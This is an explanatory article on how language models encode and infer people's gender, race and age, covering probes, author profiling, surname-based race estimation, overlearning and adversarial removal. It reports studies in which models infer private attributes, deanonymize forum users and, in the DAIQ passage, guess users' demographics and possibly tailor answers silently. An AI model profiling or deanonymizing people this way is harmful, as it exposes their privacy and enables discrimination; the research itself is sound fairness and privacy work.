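# Demographic information encoded in language model representations, and its effect on decisions about people

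## What it means for a model to encode who someone is

Demographic information in a language model is information about people's gender, race, age or social class that the model picks up as a by-product of learning from text, usually without being given demographic labels. This matters mainly because companies can use such models to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or an insurance policy, and anti-discrimination law often forbids them to base those decisions on gender or race.

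Suppose a program screens résumés for an engineering job using only their text, with no field for the applicant's gender. The part of the model called the *encoder* converts the text into a *representation*, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A *classifier* then computes a score from the representation, and the score determines whether the applicant is interviewed or rejected. If x is the text, h the encoder and c the classifier, the decision is c(h(x)), so the classifier can use only the information about the applicant that h(x) contains. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) set out the problem this way in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*.

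From 2014, a team at Amazon wrote programs that rated job candidates from one to five stars, as Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. The model had no explicit information about gender. According to Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, it learned from past hiring data that men were more likely to be hired, and it could distinguish men's résumés from women's because men more often used words such as "executed" and "captured". Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* for the American Civil Liberties Union, adds that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges. Amazon edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral, but had given up on the project by early 2017. According to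 Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company could not be sure that the tool would not learn other ways of discriminating.

### Cues, probes and leakage

Gender here is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic that a decision is not supposed to depend on. A *cue* is anything in a text that is evidence of a person's group, such as a first name, a dialect form or a college. A *proxy* is another feature that correlates with the protected attribute, so that relying on it treats groups differently. A women's college can be both, since it is a cue because it indicates the applicant's gender and acts as a proxy once a screener marks people down for it.

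To test whether a model's representations encode a protected attribute such as gender, researchers freeze the trained model, collect its representations of texts by people whose gender they know, and train a separate classifier to predict gender from those representations alone. This classifier is called a *probe* (Elazar and Goldberg call it an attacker). If it beats chance on texts it was not trained on, the attribute has *leaked*. Chance depends on the mix of people in the data. If 80% are men, always answering "man" is 80% accurate. Elazar and Goldberg therefore balance the groups, which puts chance at 50%.

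An attribute is *guarded* if no classifier of a stated kind can predict it from the representation better than chance. The stated kind might include all classifiers or only linear ones, which multiply each number in the representation by a fixed weight and add up the results. It is hard to establish that an attribute is guarded, because when one classifier fails, a better one might still succeed. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) similarly warn in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a report on an expert workshop, that anyone with a more powerful model than the one used to hide an attribute may be able to recover it.

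### Whose gender, and what kind of information

A text can carry information about the person who wrote it and about the person it describes. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, trained separate classifiers for the gender of the speaker, of the person spoken about and of the person spoken to. Their speaker classifier was right 78% of the time about speakers and only 47% of the time about the people spoken about. (In the other direction the skill carried over better: the classifier trained on people spoken about scored 68% on speakers.)

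An applicant is usually both the author and the subject of a résumé, which blurs the difference between the two. The difference reappears when the applicant doesn't do the writing, as with a reference letter or, lately, a résumé drafted by a chatbot. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from anonymous job-seekers' profiles, attaching a male or a female name to the same profile. The models' word choice changed with the name. Because the résumés had no human author, the gender reflected in the text was entirely that of the person described.

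Information about an individual also differs from a stereotype about a group. The best-known early findings in this area concern stereotypes in word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles. In that embedding, subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer". Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, found that text from the web contains a range of the associations that psychologists measure in people with the Implicit Association Test, including associations with race and gender.

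A model can encode the gender of a particular person, such as a job applicant, and it can also encode stereotypes that link words with a gender. Research on word embeddings concerns the stereotypes, since in embeddings, as Bolukbasi and colleagues note, "there are no clear individuals". Elazar and Goldberg distinguish their own work on authors from the embedding studies for the same reason. Both kinds of information can affect a single decision. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine ranking two students' web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. If the embedding places computer-science terms nearer to male names, Mary's page ranks lower, because her name signals her gender and the stereotype links computer science with men.

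### Encoded, used, and unequal

If a probe recovers gender from the screener's representations, the screener encodes gender, but its decisions may not depend on gender, because the classifier might give zero weight to the numbers that carry it. *Causal use* requires that changing the encoded attribute inside the model changes the model's output. A *disparity* is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions, and is distinct from both encoding and causal use. A screener that scores applicants only on years of experience will favour whichever group has more experience, even if nothing else in it tracks gender.

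A model can also use gender information without a gap in how well it recognises men's and women's occupations, as De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Bias in Bios*. They trained models to predict people's occupations from online biographies. One model, a neural network, put weight on the word "women" even for occupations in which it recognised men and women about equally well. This evidence comes from the network's attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to the representation. The weights are a good sign that the network used gender information, but they do not demonstrate it.

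"Fair" has several meanings in this literature, and three of them need definitions:

- A decision is *blind* to gender if it does not condition on gender, whether gender arrives as an input or the model infers it from the rest of the text.
- A decision satisfies *demographic parity* if it favours the same proportion of each group.
- A decision satisfies *equality of odds* if it favours the same proportion of each group among the qualified, and the same proportion of each group among the unqualified.

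Imagine 100 men, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 women, of whom 40 are.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Demographic parity | Equality of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 60 qualified, 0 unqualified | 40 qualified, 0 unqualified | No (60% and 40%) | Yes |
| Screener B | 50 qualified, 0 unqualified | 40 qualified, 10 unqualified | Yes (50% each) | No (83% and 100% of the qualified) |

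People disagree about which standard a decision should meet, but the table shows that decisions can meet one and fail another. It doesn't show whether Screener A was blind to gender, because the counts would be the same whether it judged skills alone or inferred each applicant's gender and used it to read an ambiguous record correctly. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes the general point that tests using only the decisions, the true outcomes and the protected attribute cannot distinguish between different ways of reaching the same decisions.

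Guarding an attribute also buys less than one might hope. Elazar and Goldberg prove that a guarded classifier satisfies demographic parity when the data are balanced as theirs are, and they go on to state that it satisfies equality of odds as well. The further claim is wrong. Let half the men and half the women be qualified, and let the representation be a single number, 1 for a qualified man or an unqualified woman and 0 for everybody else. Each value covers as many men as women, so no probe can recover gender. A classifier that interviews everyone with a 1 accepts half of each group, as parity requires, and in doing so takes every qualified man and no qualified woman. (The proof slips where it moves from the equality of two sums to the equality of their separate terms.)

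### Why leaving gender out is not enough

Hardt and colleagues consider withholding a protected attribute an ineffective way to make a screener blind to it, because other features predict the attribute. They call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and the predictive features "redundant encodings". Text contains a great many redundant encodings, and deleting the conspicuous ones leaves the others.

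De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from their biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict the subject's gender. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation so that knowing the occupation wouldn't help. A classifier that used only the set of words in each biography was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers compare the deletions to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, where the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes. The deletions narrowed the gaps between men and women in how often the occupation classifiers were right, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gaps remained large for some occupations.

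A résumé can still reveal an applicant's gender after names and other obvious clues are removed. Parasurama and Sedoc studied 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They scored each gender classifier by the probability that it would rank a random man's résumé as more male than a random woman's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After they paired men and women with similar skills, degrees and experience, a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.85. Removing names and contact details lowered the score to 0.78, and then removing words such as "waitress" lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies made no further difference. A larger neural network, which takes account of context as well as vocabulary, scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. Testing anonymisation with a simple classifier can therefore underestimate how well a stronger one could infer gender.

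The German résumés show that slight cues can reveal gender. Leininger and colleagues removed the names and made gendered job titles neutral, but a classifier using word frequencies still identified the gender of the original name for 82.5% of the résumés written by ChatGPT and 87.7% of those written by Gemini. The most consistent cue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. Word frequencies revealed almost nothing about whether the name was German or Turkish, with accuracies of 50.0% and 52.1%. Anonymisation may therefore remove most traces of some attributes, although a stronger classifier might have detected more.

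In all three studies, the researchers trained classifiers specifically to detect gender. The results show that the text contains this information, but not whether a model trained for another task keeps it. Elazar and Goldberg tested that by probing such models, and found leakage, meaning the probes could recover the information.

### The argument in five steps

The worry about screeners like Amazon's depends on a series of five claims. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for the next.

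1. Text reveals demographics. This calls for a classifier that predicts the attribute from the writing of people it was not trained on. The comparison has to hold occupation or topic steady, or the classifier may have learned only that most nurses are women.

2. Models encode demographics. Here the evidence is a probe applied to the representations of a model that its builders trained for some other task. A classifier trained on the text itself will not do, since its training rewards it for finding gender.

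3. Decisions depend on what is encoded. Only an intervention can show this. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped "he" for "she" and the like, the predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the model. That demonstrates dependence on those words. Tying the change to an encoded attribute takes an intervention on the representation.

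4. Groups are treated differently as a result. A disparity is simple to count, and the work lies in the words "as a result". The same occupation classifiers supply an example: one recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap that could reflect different specialties as well as gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, came closer by holding qualifications fixed and varying only the languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering on anonymised résumés. Across 18 language models the best- and worst-treated of eight ethnic and gender groups differed by six or seven percentage points on average. The models could also infer gender and ethnicity from those details, but Tan and colleagues say only that inference and disparity occur together, and they present the figures as a stress test, not an estimate of real discrimination.

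5. The information can and should be removed. "Can" requires a new probe, trained after the removal, and a check that the model still does its job. Parasurama and Sedoc brought their gender score down to 0.54 by deleting the 40,000 most telling features, but they measured it with a classifier trained before the deletions, and a new one might have recovered more. "Should" is a moral and legal question that no probe can answer, and removal has a price even for people who care about equal treatment: the method by which Hardt and colleagues equalise error rates between groups needs to know which group each person belongs to.

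## How text reveals the author and the person described

A person's writing contains evidence of their gender, age or ethnicity, and so does what other people write about them. Each piece of evidence is usually weak, but a page of text contains many. A classifier can therefore tell men's résumés from women's even with the names removed, and can also assign a high probability to the wrong gender for a particular person.

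### Kinds of cue

Names are often the strongest demographic cue in a text. Parents choose first names by custom and fashion, so a first name can be evidence of gender, ethnicity and age.

Dialect and spelling point to where a writer comes from, and sometimes to class or ethnicity. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of an online comment about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred from the phrase that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

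Topics can be just as revealing. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) quotes a post whose writer complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout and recalls watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. These details suggest that the writer is in Doha and is now about 28 to 33 years old.

Affiliations include colleges, clubs, churches and political parties. The women's colleges in the Amazon case are cues of this kind.

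Finally, text written about or for a person can reveal their demographics through wording they don't control and may never see. Clinicians' notes can contain clues to a patient's race, and résumés written by chatbots contain clues to the applicant's gender, such as the word *Fachkraft* in the German study.

### How weak cues add up

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Take two groups, A and B, and a text with three cues. If the cues are independent within each group, then

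odds of A after reading = odds of A before reading × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

where each r is the probability of that cue in group A divided by its probability in group B. Suppose the groups are equally common, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and each cue is twice as likely in group A. The odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89%. One cue alone would have given only 67%.

Weak cues can also reveal a person's group if there are enough of them. Ten independent cues that are each 1.2 times as likely in group A as outside it raise the probability that the person belongs to group A from 50% to 86%. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) reports a similar effect in literary style, where common words that each carry a small signal become significant over a whole corpus.

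The estimate depends on the starting odds as much as on the cues. If only one person in ten belongs to group A, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the three cues that gave 89% before now raise them only to 8 to 9, or 47%, so the writer is still slightly more likely to belong to group B.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cues are independent within each group. Suppose the three cues are mentions of a sorority, its house and its spring ball, and that anyone who mentions one mentions them all. The three cues then provide only as much evidence as one, so the correct probability is 67%, but a classifier that multiplies the ratios will give 89%. The general rule replaces r₂ with the ratio for the second cue *among people who show the first*. That ratio is 1 if the second cue is redundant. It can also be larger than r₂, in which case the classifier's estimate is too low.

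This has happened in practice. Lenders and health insurers in the United States often hold no record of their customers' race, so regulators and researchers estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname and of people in a given area:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(race | area) / P(race)

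The formula divides by the group's share of the whole population because the surname and area figures each include that share, which should count only once. For example, a group might make up 20% of the country, 50% of the people with a certain surname and 50% of a certain neighbourhood. Somebody with that surname in that neighbourhood then has an 80% chance of belonging to the group under the formula, because each cue multiplies the odds by four.

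BISG wrongly assumes that surname and area are independent within each race. Greengard and Gelman (2023) note in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. Korean surnames are therefore more common among Fort Lee's Asian residents than BISG assumes, so it tends to understate the probability that a resident with one is Asian.

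To isolate this error, Greengard and Gelman ran BISG with exact figures for Florida's registered voters, who state their race when they register. BISG still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and its estimate was at least a quarter too low in nearly half of the counties.

### Ethnicity from names

BISG also depends on a Census Bureau table that gives the racial make-up only of surnames with at least 100 bearers. About a tenth of the population have rarer surnames, and for them BISG can use only their area. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, used a ready-made text encoder, which gives similar representations to names with similar forms or origins. They trained a network to predict race from these representations and applied it to names missing from the table.

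Their best version uses the whole name, so it can learn which first names go with which surnames. They trained it on two million voters from four Southern states and tested it in two others. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, the average error in the estimated Hispanic share of a neighbourhood fell from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0.

A general-purpose language model can infer race from names and places without a lookup table. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested whether six models could identify the race of voters in Florida and North Carolina from their names and counties. The main samples contained 2,500 voters from each of four groups, so guessing would score 25%. On 10,000 Florida voters, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 68.2% for Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

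The paper's abstract compares Gemini's "up to 84.7%" with BISG's 68.2%, which is a little misleading because the 84.7% comes from a separate sample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%. Gemini led BISG by 15.6 points on the large sample and 4.9 on the small one.

Half of the larger lead comes from giving Gemini first and middle names. It scored 76.0% with only the surname and county, which is what BISG uses, and adding the other names raised its score by 7.8 points. Gemini identified 82% of Black voters, compared with 49% for BISG, and Dasanaike thinks first and middle names explain much of that improvement. Adding party registration helped less, raising accuracy on the 300 voters from 84.7% to 86.7%, a net gain of six people.

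Names reveal ethnicity only where custom links the two. Gemini correctly identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon from their names but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, below the 14.3% expected from guessing at random among the seven sects. In India, it chose the correct caste category out of four for 74.0% of landowners in Bihar but only 57.0% of village council heads in Rajasthan, where names are less consistently linked to caste.

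### Profiling people from what they write

*Author profiling* means inferring personal attributes from someone's writing. Staab and colleagues trace it to at least 2007, when researchers profiled the writers of English emails. From 2013, a yearly competition called PAN supplied shared datasets, mostly of tweets, usually labeled only for gender and age. Until recently, anyone who wanted to infer another attribute had to find texts by people whose attribute was already known and train a new classifier on them.

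Large language models can infer personal attributes from what someone writes. Staab and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes of each user, such as sex, age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time overall, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that removes places, dates, ages and organisations, but it left regional slang and other context. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names.

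Researchers have gone further since those 2023 results. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a GPT-4 system that listed an average of 86 attributes for each Reddit user. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues built an agent that identified the people behind pseudonymous accounts on the technology forum Hacker News with high precision. Once someone knows a person's name, that person's demographics are usually easy to look up.

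It is less clear how much of this ability remains when the topic is held constant. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even small models predicted gender and age from Reddit comments better than a naive guess, but their success varied by forum.

The most demanding recent test, in *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026), used podcast transcripts. A model read the words of two speakers and scored how likely they were to be the same sex, a task where guessing gives an error rate of 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 37.7% when the speakers came from different episodes and 43.7% when they came from the same episode, and so were probably discussing the same things. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had an error rate of 42% in both cases. So short transcripts contain some information about the speakers' sex besides topic, but not much.

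An error rate of 37.7% is better than it looks, because the model has to judge two people correctly. Someone who guessed each speaker's sex separately with 75% accuracy would misjudge 37.5% of pairs.

### What guessing would score

Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score from always guessing the largest group. That score depends on the *base rates*, the share of each group among the people tested. *Language Models Model Us*, a research post from 2024, makes this comparison for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model's input was about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles, whose owners had stated their own demographic attributes.

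| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 was about as accurate on sexual orientation as on age. That accuracy was better than guessing for age, but always answering "straight" would have been far more accurate for orientation. The result for gender is solid. Accuracy fell only from 90% to 88% in one comparison that excluded profiles with words explicitly revealing the author's gender, and it was still 80% on student essays about set topics.

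When a group is small, even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it places in that group. Suppose 7% of people aren't straight, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. About 60% of the people it labels as not straight will be straight, because there are so many more straight people for it to mislabel.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that predictions of age from a model's internal state were off by 6.56 years on average. Always guessing the median age, the numerical equivalent of always naming the largest group, was off by 11.30 years.

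The same classifier's accuracy also changes with the mix of people. In Dasanaike's study, Gemini's accuracy was 90.4% on a sample of local officials and 83.8% in Florida. About 65% of the officials were White, and White names are generally easier to classify.

### Where the labels come from

To measure how accurate these inferences are, someone has to decide what the right answers are. Florida's voters and the owners of the dating profiles reported their own attributes. Staab and colleagues read the Reddit profiles and inferred the attributes themselves, then kept only the labels of which they were at least "quite certain". Almost three-quarters of the labels they had assigned were in the two easiest of their five difficulty levels.

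This makes the test partly circular, since it measures whether GPT-4 agrees with confident human readers. Suppose readers feel sure about 60 of 100 writers and are wrong about six of those 60. A model that reproduces all 60 judgements will score 100%, even though it is wrong about the six writers whose text is misleading and was not tested on the 40 whose text is ambiguous.

The test is only partly circular. The human readers could search the web and see which forums the comments came from, and they needed the forum names for 51 of the labels. GPT-4 saw only the text and still got many of those 51 right. The 85.5% is good evidence that a model can do what an attentive reader does, much faster, but it doesn't measure how often a model would be right about Reddit users in general.

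Other ways of labelling have their own weaknesses:

- Tsaprazlis and colleagues took their labels from software that analyses the speaker's voice. These labels don't depend on the words, so the test isn't circular. Human listeners agreed with the software on 98% of recordings for sex but only 64% for age, which may be one reason why the language models did no better than chance on age.
- Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, needed the race and gender of people who had written well-known quotations. They used the database Wikidata, and where it had no entry they asked two language models and kept the authors on whom both agreed. A manual check of 200 authors found errors for 1%.
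- The 300 authors in the study of recurrent state are synthetic. In that dataset language models received invented profiles and wrote comments to match. The labels are correct by construction, but the text may reflect a model's idea of how a 50-year-old writes.

The text is the only source of facts about a fictional character, so a label can legitimately be taken from it. However, a classifier can identify gender simply from the pronouns. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) therefore sets up two versions of its test of gender in stories, one with the full text and one with the characters' names and openly gendered words deleted.

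Guessed labels can also hide a disparity. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard way of estimating disparities with BISG is biased unless the outcome is independent of race among people who share a surname, an area and any other recorded characteristics. Suppose half the loan applicants with a particular surname and neighbourhood are Black and half are White, and a lender approves 60% of the Black applicants and 80% of the White ones. BISG gives every applicant a 50% probability of being Black, so the estimated approval rate is 70% for both races.

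### When cues mislead or are missing

Cues that are accurate on average mislead about people who don't resemble their group. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) is a small study of such people. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, answered an exam question about happiness by hand. The 17-year-old wrote formally and with many qualifications, and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models, five of them at or near the frontier in mid-2026, to match the answers to the students' ages and genders.

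Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 8% of trials, and DeepSeek V4 did so in 90%. Across all three answers, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, compared with 33% for random matching, and its average reported confidence was 88%. In three of the six models, mistakes were more common when confidence was higher.

Every model did worse without the list of ages to choose from. When asked to estimate the 17-year-old's age, three models never came within three years, and the best model came that close a third of the time.

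Context changed some of the results. A reminder that writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. Describing the answers as coming from a community-college biology final lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%.

Lee chose these texts because they are atypical of their writers' age groups, which limits what the errors prove. If formal, qualified prose really is more common among adults, a reader who applied Bayes' rule perfectly could also confidently attribute this answer to an adult. As Lee acknowledges, three texts on one topic can't show how often models misjudge age in general, and there was no comparison with human readers. The texts do show that errors can fall on people who write unlike most others their age, which an average error rate would hide.

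BISG has a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Dasanaike found that it misclassified about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. This is probably because BISG counts living in a mostly White area as evidence of being White.

Models sometimes name a demographic group even when the text contains no real cue. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and had them infer who was asking. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named a gender, race, income level, type of location and level of education for almost every question. The usual answers were male, White, high-income, urban and highly educated. GPT-5 almost always declined to answer.

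The prompt explains much of this guessing. It offered two options for each attribute, such as "Male" and "Female", and didn't indicate that a model could decline. When Panda and colleagues told the models to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, though some models still inferred a high level of education.

A forced choice also exaggerates small leanings. A model that puts the probability of a male author at 55% for every question may answer "male" nearly every time. The results show the direction of the models' leanings, but not their size or whether the models make such guesses unprompted.

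Panda and colleagues suggest that language models silently tailor answers to an assumed user. To look for signs of this, they had three models answer the same questions with no information about the user, then for a male user and for a female user. The answer given without user information was slightly closer to the version for the gender that the model had guessed. This fits their suggestion, but the topic of the question could produce the same pattern. A question about cybersecurity might lead a model both to guess "male" and to give a technical answer, without the guess affecting the answer.

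## How classifiers trained for other tasks learn demographics

A résumé can reveal an applicant's gender, but a classifier trained only to pick good applicants might not keep that information in its representations. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training text classifiers on tasks with no inherent connection to race, gender or age, then probing their representations for those attributes.

### The experiment on tweets

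Elazar and Goldberg were interested in decisions about credit, insurance and hiring, but they used tweets because they knew of no suitable public dataset that also recorded protected attributes. For a sentiment task, they collected tweets with happy or sad emojis, deleted the emojis, and trained a model to predict which kind each tweet had contained. For a mention task, they deleted the usernames of other people from tweets and trained a model to predict whether each tweet had contained any.

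The encoder was an LSTM, a network that read each text one word at a time and updated a list of 300 numbers after each word. The list after the last word was the text's representation, and a small classifier used it to predict the sentiment or the mention. The researchers then probed the trained encoder for the author's race, gender or age, reducing each attribute to two groups: Black or White, male or female, and 18 to 34 or over 34.

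They also balanced the data so that each group wrote half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones, as well as half of the tweets with mentions and half of those without. Knowing a tweet's sentiment therefore didn't help predict which group its author belonged to, and a probe could beat 50% only by using other information in the representation.

| Task | Attribute | Classifier trained on the attribute itself | Probe, balanced data | Probe, skewed data |
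|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

The probes beat chance in every case. Classifiers trained on the demographic attribute itself give a rough measure of how much information there was to find. Probes of the encoders trained on balanced data reached between 43% and 64% of those classifiers' margin over chance.

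Real data are seldom balanced. In a set of CVs labelled by suitability for management, for example, few of the people labelled suitable might be women. The skewed datasets have this kind of imbalance, with one group writing 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The probe still used balanced tweets, because otherwise it could have scored 80% by inferring the group from the sentiment alone. Leakage rose by nine points for race in the sentiment task, but by only 0.3 points for age. The sentiment classifier's accuracy also rose, from 67.4% to 79.5%, presumably because race now helped predict sentiment.

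Elazar and Goldberg then probed DeepMoji, an existing encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis best suits a sentence. The probes recovered race 84.7% of the time, gender 67.2% and age 67.1%, about as well as classifiers trained directly on those attributes. This result is less controlled than the others because DeepMoji's training data wasn't balanced. Some emojis are much more common in some groups, so demographic information may have helped DeepMoji predict them.

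The race labels were based partly on language. The tweets came from a corpus whose compilers had estimated each author's race statistically from the author's location and the words of the tweets. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets for which the estimate had at least 80% confidence, and treated African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and White authors. A Black author who tweets in Standard American English may well be labeled White. The probes therefore recovered something closer to dialect than to race as people would report it, which is why the researchers call the dataset an extreme case. The gender and age labels don't have this problem, because annotators took them from people's names, photographs and LinkedIn profiles.

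### Why balanced data does not prevent leakage

Balancing removes the link between the attribute and the label, but a representation contains much more than the label. For example, an encoder might produce just two numbers for each tweet. The first is 1 if the tweet is happy and 0 if it is sad, and the second is 1 for African-American English and 0 for Standard American English. In a balanced dataset, the four combinations are equally common. A sentiment classifier that uses only the first number is always right, and a probe that uses the second number still recovers the dialect every time.

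Training reduces a *loss*, a measure of the errors in the predictions c(h(x)). Because the classifier ignores the second number, changing that number doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't remove it.

In a real encoder the task and the attribute are harder to separate. People who write in different dialects use different words when they are happy, and a good sentiment model has to recognise all of them. If the encoder represents each dialect's words even slightly differently, a probe can tell the dialects apart from the same features that help with the task.

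*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports experiments on artificial data in which the researchers controlled which features were relevant to a task. Training strengthened the relevant features but only partly suppressed the irrelevant ones. The trained networks' representations were also more similar to those of an untrained network than to those of networks trained on a different task. Some of the information a probe finds may therefore have passed through from the input regardless of training.

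In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) probed BERT, a larger encoder already trained on a great deal of general text, before and after training it for a task. Comparing the two shows what the task training itself contributes. They scored their probes by F1, which is similar to accuracy when the groups are balanced. Training BERT to predict the sentiment of tweets raised the score for the author's race from 74.3 to 81.7, and training it to predict mentions raised the score for gender from 60.9 to 68.6. But in five collections of dialogue and other text, where the attribute was the gender of the person spoken about, training for sentiment lowered the score every time, in one case from 78.6 to 67.4. So training can strengthen or weaken the encoding of an attribute that the task doesn't need, and it is hard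 to know in advance which will happen.

### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019) introduced the term *overlearning* in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. A model overlearns if, while training for a simple objective, it also learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of that objective.

One model predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews by 137 people. A probe on its last layer identified the correct author for 33.1% of reviews, compared with 15.9% for always choosing the most frequent author. Another model predicted age from tweets by 151 people, and a probe identified the author 38.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the same baseline. Each Twitter author has only one age, so training a model to predict age also rewards recognising the author.

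Song and Shmatikov's most convincing case involves photographs. They trained a network to distinguish men's faces from women's, using faces of a single race, and then probed its representations of faces of four races. The probe identified race correctly 61% to 62% of the time, whichever race the network had trained on. This accuracy was almost the same as for a network trained on all four races, and far above the 42.5% from always guessing the largest group. Race never varied during training, so the network can't have learned it as a shortcut for predicting gender.

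Song and Shmatikov trace this to the early layers, where a network trained on gender and one trained on race developed very similar features early in training. They conjecture that varied data force a network to learn general features, which are also useful for other tasks. As partial support, they found that a gender classifier trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting state than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people. They also suggest there may be no set of features that reveals the gender of a face without revealing its race. If something similar is true of text, no method could remove an attribute completely without making the model worse at its task.

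### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training is an attempt to remove the attribute while the model is learning. It adds a second classifier, the *adversary*, which predicts the protected attribute from the representation. Training adjusts the adversary to improve its predictions and adjusts the encoder to make them worse. Let y be the task label, z the protected attribute and L the loss. There are then two objectives:

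- The adversary minimises L(adv(h(x)), z).
- The encoder and the task classifier minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z).

The minus sign means the encoder does better when the adversary does worse, and λ sets how much this counts relative to the task.

A device called the gradient-reversal layer makes it possible to train all the parts together. A gradient indicates, for each weight in a network, how the loss would change if the weight increased slightly, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. For each batch of tweets, training goes through these steps:

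1. The encoder computes the representations and passes them to the task classifier and the adversary. The reversal layer lets them through unchanged.
2. The two classifiers make their predictions, which give two losses.
3. The gradient of the adversary's loss travels backwards through the adversary and changes its weights so that it predicts race better.
4. When this gradient reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The encoder's weights therefore change in the direction that makes the adversary worse.
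5. The gradient of the task loss reaches the encoder without any reversal, so the encoder also changes to predict sentiment better.

When Elazar and Goldberg trained their sentiment model in this way, the adversary's accuracy on race soon dropped to about 50% and stayed near that level for the rest of training. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. These results suggested that the encoder had removed information about race.

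They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe, which reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a probe reached 59.7%. The first probe had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, so a more powerful classifier or extra data can't explain the gap between the adversary's 49.0% and that probe's 56.0%.

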